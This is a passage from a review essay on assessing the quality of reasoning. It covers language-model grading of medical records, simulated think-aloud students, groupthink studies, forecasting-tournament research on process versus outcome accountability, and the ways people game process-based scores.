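All these studies treat human grades as the right answer, at least to begin with. If supervisors mark a trainee down because the patient died, a program that learns from their marks may do the same whenever the file shows that the patient died. It will then score well for accuracy because it has reproduced their bias.

*Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* (Nogales, Denizon and colleagues, 2026) also checked the human grades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded 79 patient records written by Spanish medical students on about 48 yes-or-no items, and agreed with the teachers on 85% of them. Three experienced professors then reviewed the disagreements and sided with the software in 63.8% of cases, which raised its measured accuracy to 94.6%. That figure is probably too high, because the professors could see the software's reasons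 before their final decision and did not review the items on which the software and the original teacher agreed, where both might have been wrong.

Low agreement with people can also make software look worse than it is. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three people and five language models sorted teachers' messages to an AI assistant into 72 categories. Any two people overlapped on about 52% of the categories that either had chosen, while people and models overlapped on only 30%. By the usual standard, the software had done badly. But an education researcher who compared pairs of answers without knowing who had produced them preferred the human one 51.5% of the time and the software's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

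In the judge's opinion, the people had sometimes agreed on a mistake, and they tended to use the category for reading and writing skills too sparingly. In disputed cases, the judge endorsed that category 61% of the time when software had applied it and 30% when a person had. The software did much worse where a teacher's purpose was implied but not stated. For the category of adapting a task to pupils of different abilities, the judge endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the software's. There was only one judge, so these figures don't prove who was right. But unstated purposes are common in professional reasoning too, so an organisation should have someone grade a sample blind before it relies on software for categories that depend on them.

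### Fluent text and simulated participants

A confident, well-organised note may score higher than its reasoning deserves. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that Revised-IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. Software that favours good writing might repeat that bias in every note in a hospital. The Spanish study shows some sign of leniency. Before the professors' review, Claude gave credit for about 40% of the items that teachers had marked as missing or wrong, and afterwards the figure was still about 17%. This does not show that polished writing was the cause. Researchers could test that by rewriting weak notes in better prose, without changing the reasoning, and checking whether their scores rose.

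*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud with about 192,000 records of reasoning by AI models. People's reasoning tended to become incoherent when they got a problem wrong, while the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when they were wrong. A grader who treats a muddled argument as a warning sign will therefore miss many mistakes in text that an AI has written or smoothed out.

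This difference is also a reason not to replace participants with AI to save money. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and produce the next remark. Its remarks were longer, more coherent and less varied than the students' own. After a student had said only "Two atoms", it set out a formula and solved the whole problem.

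The model also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but it put their average chance of success at 69%. When the researchers gave it more information about the problem and what the student had done so far, its estimate rose to 83%. It could barely distinguish the steps students would get right from those they would get wrong.

Borchers and colleagues used data from only ten students and deliberately gave minimal instructions to GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model. A newer model given examples of real students' speech might sound much more like a novice. Simulated transcripts could be useful for training coders or trying out a coding scheme. But a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors consider a clot in the lung has to ask them, because a simulation can only reflect what is already known or assumed about them.

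### Recording people at work

Recordings of professionals usually contain other people's private information. A doctor thinking aloud about a real patient may name the patient, and removing the name from the transcript leaves it in the recording. Tolle and colleagues recommend software that runs on the researcher's own computer, so that no outside company receives the audio. Privacy rules also make systems harder to test. The New York team could not test its best language model in Cincinnati because the two institutions had not yet completed a data-sharing contract.

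Professionals also have reason to worry. No employer would have coded everyone's speech when each hour cost several hundred dollars. Now that the software costs less than a dollar per hour of speech, a manager could record and score every case discussion, then search the results for the social worker who most often fails to mention a second explanation. She might need help, or she might just say less of her reasoning aloud. Once she knows about the search, she may also start mentioning a second explanation just for show.

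An organisation can reduce this risk by using invented cases, deleting the audio once someone has checked the transcript, and keeping individual scores from whoever decides pay and promotion. The Defense Intelligence Agency publishes its reasoning grades only as totals for the whole organisation. Totals are less useful to an analyst who wants to improve, so it might be better to give each person her own results and her manager only the totals.

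## Does better reasoning lead to better decisions?

A manager might search recorded case discussions for social workers who never mention a second explanation. This assumes that people who consider more than one explanation make better decisions. The American intelligence standards rest on a similar assumption, which Marcoci and colleagues identified but left for later research.

The assumption combines three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The first is that well-reasoned decisions turn out better, on average, than badly reasoned ones. The second is that people decide better when somebody gets them to reason better, which does not follow from the first. Good forecasters might write thoughtful explanations because they know a lot, and teaching forecasters who know little to write thoughtfully would then achieve little. The third is that good reasoning is worth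 having whatever the result, because it is fair to people, lets others challenge the decision or helps colleagues learn.

### Presidents in a crisis

In the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, a close-knit group's wish to agree overrides its judgement. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) tested part of this theory in *Decision Making during International Crises*, using 19 crises that American presidents and their advisers handled between 1947 and 1973. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision making, such as a poor search for information or a failure to consider risks. Outside experts rated how each crisis ended for US interests and for international conflict. On both measures, crises with more symptoms tended to end worse.

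*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19 crises. New evidence suggested that the study's sources on it were incomplete, and Welch questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek and his co-authors replied in the same journal issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). A single case can't overturn a pattern across 19, but if the sources were inadequate for the crisis historians know best, the grades for more obscure ones may also be unreliable.

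The missile crisis is also hard to grade because it involved more than one decision, and a single score would hide differences between them. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis by McCauley, who argued that President Kennedy's group first decided quickly that it needed a tough military response, then carefully considered what form the response should take. McCauley saw groupthink in the first decision but not the second.

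Hindsight is probably a bigger problem. Even if the people grading the process ignored the outcome, they relied on accounts by participants and historians who knew how the decision had turned out. A disaster prompts inquiries that look for ignored warnings, while people rarely investigate a success as thoroughly. Outcome bias could therefore produce some of the correlation.

*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) found a similar link in 31 later cases, from 1975 to 1993. Schafer and Crichlow coded each case from published material, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. How the group was organised and how well it processed information were both related to the outcomes, while the difficulty of the situation mattered very little. This makes it less likely that the original finding, from 19 cases, was due to chance. However,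 the later study also relied on accounts written after the event, so it still has the problem of hindsight.

### Forecasters' explanations

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this problem because people explain their forecasts before anyone knows what will happen. From 2010 the US intelligence community's research agency ran tournaments with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile by a certain date. One forecaster reasoned that the country's leader seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last known launch had been in 2017. The second forecaster had used a comparison class, a set of similar cases that shows how often such events happen.

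Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to look for comparison classes in explanations like these and to score their "dialectical complexity", which is roughly how far a writer grapples with competing views. They then compared each forecaster's average scores with the forecaster's accuracy.

| | 2019 tournament | 2010–2015 tournament |
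|---|---|---|
| Sample | 485 people recruited online | 1,948 yearly records of volunteers, including top performers |
| Explanations | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of accuracy with comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of accuracy with dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These links are real but modest. If you picked two forecasters at random, the one with the higher reasoning score would be more accurate about 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.20, and about 60% of the time with 0.32.

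Length explains part of the link between comparison classes and accuracy. In the 2019 tournament, longer explanations contained many more comparison classes, and the number of words had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy. Among people who wrote equal amounts, the correlation between comparison classes and accuracy falls from 0.18 to about 0.14.

Forecasters' own reports of their reasoning were less informative. In the final year of the earlier tournament, they could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. The ticks correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of what they wrote.

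In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), forecasters also rated some of the explanations written by other forecasters, without seeing who had written them or what probability the writer had given. They rated, from 1 to 5, how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the tournament's advice on good forecasting. According to the paper's *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, forecasters whose explanations were rated higher tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27. This is probably the most direct evidence that a reasoning audit measures something related to good judgement, at least in forecasting.

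### What executives remember

In a much-quoted business survey, process appears far more important than analysis. Lovallo and Sibony (2010), in *The case for behavioral strategy*, asked managers about 1,048 major decisions, such as acquisitions and new products. The managers rated the results and reported how far they had followed 17 practices. Eight of these concerned analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine concerned process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's.

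Lovallo and Sibony conclude that process mattered six times as much as analysis. In their chart, process accounts for 53% of performance, analysis for 8%, and the industry and company for 39%. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the variation that the statistical model explained, and the article doesn't report how much that was. If the model explained a fifth of the variation in performance, process would account for only about 11% of the total variation.

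The difference between process and analysis is smaller for return on investment, which was available for 673 decisions. Decisions in the top quarter for process returned 6.9 percentage points more than those in the bottom quarter, and the gap for analysis was 5.3 points. These gains probably overlap, because almost no decisions with a very strong process had very poor analysis.

A more serious weakness is that the managers knew how their decisions had turned out. A manager may remember a meeting as a frank debate if the acquisition it approved succeeded, but remember that nobody dared to object if the acquisition failed. McKinsey's *Flaws in strategic decision making*, another survey, found that executives who were satisfied with an outcome tended to rate the process highly. This could mean that good processes lead to better outcomes, or that success makes people remember the process more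 favorably.

To reduce this danger, Lovallo and Sibony had managers describe their company's typical process and list several decisions before choosing one, and left the questions about performance until the end. This kept the questionnaire from drawing attention to the result, but a manager was unlikely to have forgotten that a major acquisition had failed.

In Harvard Business Review (2011), Lovallo, Sibony and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman left out these caveats when they wrote that organisations that worked at reducing bias "achieved returns up to seven percentage points higher". The survey found a difference by comparing managers' recollections of past decisions. It did not test what happens when a company changes its process.

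### Why the correlations are weak

A correlation of 0.27 may understate how closely reasoning and accuracy are related, because researchers measure both imperfectly. Graders disagree, and a good forecaster can have an unlucky year. The usual correction for unreliability is:

estimated correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the grades × reliability of the outcome scores)

The supplement doesn't report the reliability of either score. Suppose that it was 0.80 for the grades, since each explanation had about ten raters, and 0.60 for accuracy:

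estimated correlation = 0.27 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 = 0.39

The answer depends heavily on these assumptions. Reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 would give 0.32, and 0.60 and 0.40 would give 0.55.

The same formula in reverse shows why a small study can easily find nothing. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.39, and that an agency has one rater per report, with the Melbourne raters' reliability of 0.366. Each analyst makes only a few forecasts a year, so accuracy has a reliability of 0.20. The agency should then expect to observe a correlation of:

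0.39 × √(0.366 × 0.20) = 0.11

It would need more than 600 analysts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

Restricted range weakens correlations as well. A hospital employs only doctors who have passed their exams, so it sees little of the difference between good and terrible reasoning. If the spread of reasoning scores in a wider group is u times as large, then:

correlation in the wider group = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

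With r = 0.20 and a spread 1.5 times as wide, this gives 0.30 ÷ √1.05 = 0.29. The increase from 0.20 to 0.29 is close to the difference between the two tournaments' correlations for dialectical complexity. The earlier tournament included both untrained volunteers working alone and superforecasters, the best performers from previous years, who worked in teams. Wider differences in skill may therefore explain its higher correlations. But those groups also differed in training and teamwork, so individual reasoning may not account for all of the extra correlation.

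Neither correction makes the scores more useful to a manager, who has to act on the noisy grades she has. The correction for unreliability also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. In the business survey, the same manager rated both the process and the results, so remembering a decision too favorably would raise both ratings. The correction would then make an already inflated figure even larger.

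### Process or outcome accountability

To find out whether better reasoning causes better decisions, researchers have to change how people reason. Many experiments do this through accountability. People expect an assessor to judge either how they reached their answers (process accountability) or only the answers (outcome accountability).

Chang and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind during the 2014–2015 season of the forecasting tournament. They gave 1,850 people 90 minutes of training on how to forecast, including advice to look for comparison classes, search for information and review past mistakes. They then randomly assigned people to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mix of the two. About a third of the participants worked alone and the rest in teams.

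Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of people's explanations. The other half came from counting behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and clicking on links to news stories.

The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which add up the squared errors in the probabilities. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% for every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the scores for the average forecast of each group over 135 questions:

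| Accountable for | Brier score | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to update a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

People accountable for outcomes did best. On a yes-or-no question, their score is equivalent to giving the right answer a 63% chance every time, compared with 59% for people accountable for process. The gap between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller, at 0.018, and barely significant, and it disappeared on another measure of accuracy. These individuals were about equally accurate on early questions, but those accountable for outcomes were more accurate on later ones.

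Across all the groups, people who reported using more of the recommended techniques were more accurate. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate, which suggests that rewarding good process does not necessarily improve results. A habit can be more common among good forecasters even if adopting it doesn't improve a person's accuracy.

The experiment doesn't show that attention to process is harmful, though. People accountable for outcomes received an accuracy score about three times a month. Those accountable for process learned how the questions had turned out but got a detailed account of their accuracy only at the end of the season. For the first three months, they also received only examples of good explanations, not ratings of their own. The outcome group's better feedback may therefore explain some of the difference. Both groups also received the same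 process advice, so the experiment compared two ways of motivating people who had already learned a good process.

Process accountability may still be better than no accountability. A separate group with no training, feedback or accountability scored 0.411, much worse than any group in the table. But these people joined through a different route, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers assigned them at random.

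Karvetski and colleagues estimate that, over four years of the tournament, training improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations and working in a team by 0.18, while holding people accountable for their process added only 0.04. These are effects of whole programmes, so they may not all come from better reasoning. A team, for example, may improve someone's forecasts by giving her information without changing how she reasons. Training doesn't always help. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, among people accountable for outcomes, the trained group did no better than an untrained one. In child protection, the SAAF trial found no evidence that training and new forms improved assessments or protected children better.

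### Simple and complex tasks

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments that compared holding people accountable for their outcomes with holding them accountable for their process. On average, performance was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability, which was not a significant difference. But when the researchers divided the tasks by complexity, performance under process accountability was 0.96 standard deviations higher than under outcome accountability on simple tasks and 0.48 lower on complex ones.

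The pattern is plausible, but those figures are less reliable than they appear. Only three experiments used simple tasks, and results varied widely within each group. The review's table of studies also appears to contain mistakes. It lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for the forecasting tournament and for an unrelated computer simulation, and its rows add up to 1,362 participants, although the total in the text is 1,080.

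de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, offer an explanation for the pattern. In three experiments, process accountability improved judgements when each cue counted separately, as in a weighted sum. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on others. They suggest that having to justify a judgement makes people analyse the cues more carefully, but doesn't help them to recognise a whole pattern.

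A social worker can add up separate warning signs, but it is much harder for her to explain why the combination of a cheerful child, a tidy house and an oddly rehearsed story worries her when none of them would alone.

### Accurate intuition

If people can judge well without being able to say how, a low score for reasoning may penalise an excellent decision. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993) collects research on how experienced people decide in natural settings, where they often rely on intuition. The medical evidence partly supports this objection. Specialists answering exam questions about diagnosis described simple pattern recognition more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

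But a person can feel just as certain about a bad intuition. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying firefighters, argued in 2009 that intuition is trustworthy only where the situation has reliable cues and people have had the chance to learn them. An anaesthetist finds out within minutes whether she has misjudged a dose, but a social worker who closes a file may never find out whether that was a mistake.

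The best evidence that an intuition is skilled is a record of past results, which is an outcome measure. Without such a record, it is reasonable to ask for more explanation, though this will sometimes penalise someone with good judgement. Researchers can also use judgement analysis to check whether an expert's answers depend on the facts that should matter, without asking the expert for reasons.

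Chang and colleagues also note, from the same paper by Kahneman and Klein, that people tend to do worse than algorithms in highly predictable settings because their attention lapses. If an organisation can write down exactly what good reasoning requires, it may be able to give the job to a computer.

### When asking for reasons does harm

Asking people to explain themselves may also make some judgements worse. Welton Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally didn't improve judgements on highly unpredictable or politically charged tasks, and sometimes harmed them. One possible reason is that people choose an answer they can defend. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes two errors people make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying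 too far from them. A rubric protects an organisation against people who stray, but it may encourage others to follow a rule that no longer fits.

Asking people to justify their decisions doesn't always make those decisions worse. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) found that having to justify the judgment process changed neither people's accuracy nor the strategies they used. Much of the evidence against process accountability also compares it with outcome accountability, so it doesn't show whether people decide worse when they explain their reasoning than when they don't. An organisation that worries about the effect could test it by having some people justify their decisions in writing and others not, on cases where it can later check the answers.

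### Writing for the grader

Once people know how an assessor will score their reasoning, they can improve the score without improving the reasoning. In the forecasting tournament, explanations by people accountable for process scored 0.17 points higher on the five-point scale than explanations by people accountable for outcomes. The difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers controlled for the length of the explanations and the number of techniques people said they had used. Karvetski and colleagues found that process accountability lengthened explanations by about 21 words, from a baseline of 32.

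Longer explanations led more readers to change their forecasts, and across all groups 85% of such changes improved accuracy. Changes that followed process-accountable explanations helped as much as those that followed others. The extra effort therefore helped colleagues, though it apparently did little for the writers' own accuracy.

The counts of behaviour were even easier to game. People usually click on a news story because they want to read it, but once clicks earn points, a forecaster can click without reading. To guard against this, the researchers told people roughly how the score worked but not which actions counted. That is possible in a tournament, but an employer can hardly base promotions on a secret formula.

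Organisations can also fake a good process. Lovallo and Sibony warn that it is easy to stage a debate to justify a decision that the chief executive has already made. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that cycles of blame reward "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform". They recommend scoring accuracy as well as process.

The tournament supports that remedy. People judged on both process and outcome wrote explanations almost as persuasive as those of people judged on process alone, and individually they forecast about as well as people judged on outcome alone. Padding an explanation could raise only the half of their score that was based on process. But the remedy requires frequent, checkable results, which a child protection agency doesn't have. An assessor there can at least vary the cases, ask unexpected questions about the reasoning,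 and refuse to give marks for length.

### Value apart from the result

Suppose a magistrate decides bail by tossing a coin. The defendant has good reason to complain even if the decision turns out to be right. She owed him a decision based on the facts of his case, and he can't challenge a coin toss by showing that she misunderstood a fact. This argument holds whether or not better reasoning is correlated with better outcomes.

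Some process measures are better supported than others. A magistrate's written reasons let a court check whether the law and evidence support her decision. They protect much less against unfairness, because they may not be her real reasons. To find out whether she treats similar defendants alike, researchers would do better to analyse many of her decisions than to grade her explanations.

People can sometimes be held accountable without explaining their reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence estimates scored for accuracy, partly so that rival politicians can see that the estimates aren't slanted towards one side. A published record of forecasts and results may reassure a sceptical opponent more than an eloquent report would.

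Whether explanations help people learn is partly an empirical question, and the forecasters who improved after reading other people's explanations are evidence that they do. An explanation can help even if it doesn't accurately describe how the writer reached the conclusion. A trainee can learn from a consultant's account of why a swollen leg suggests a clot even if the consultant recognised the clot at once and worked out the reasons later. But if the trainee wants to learn to recognise a clot that quickly, the account may mislead her.
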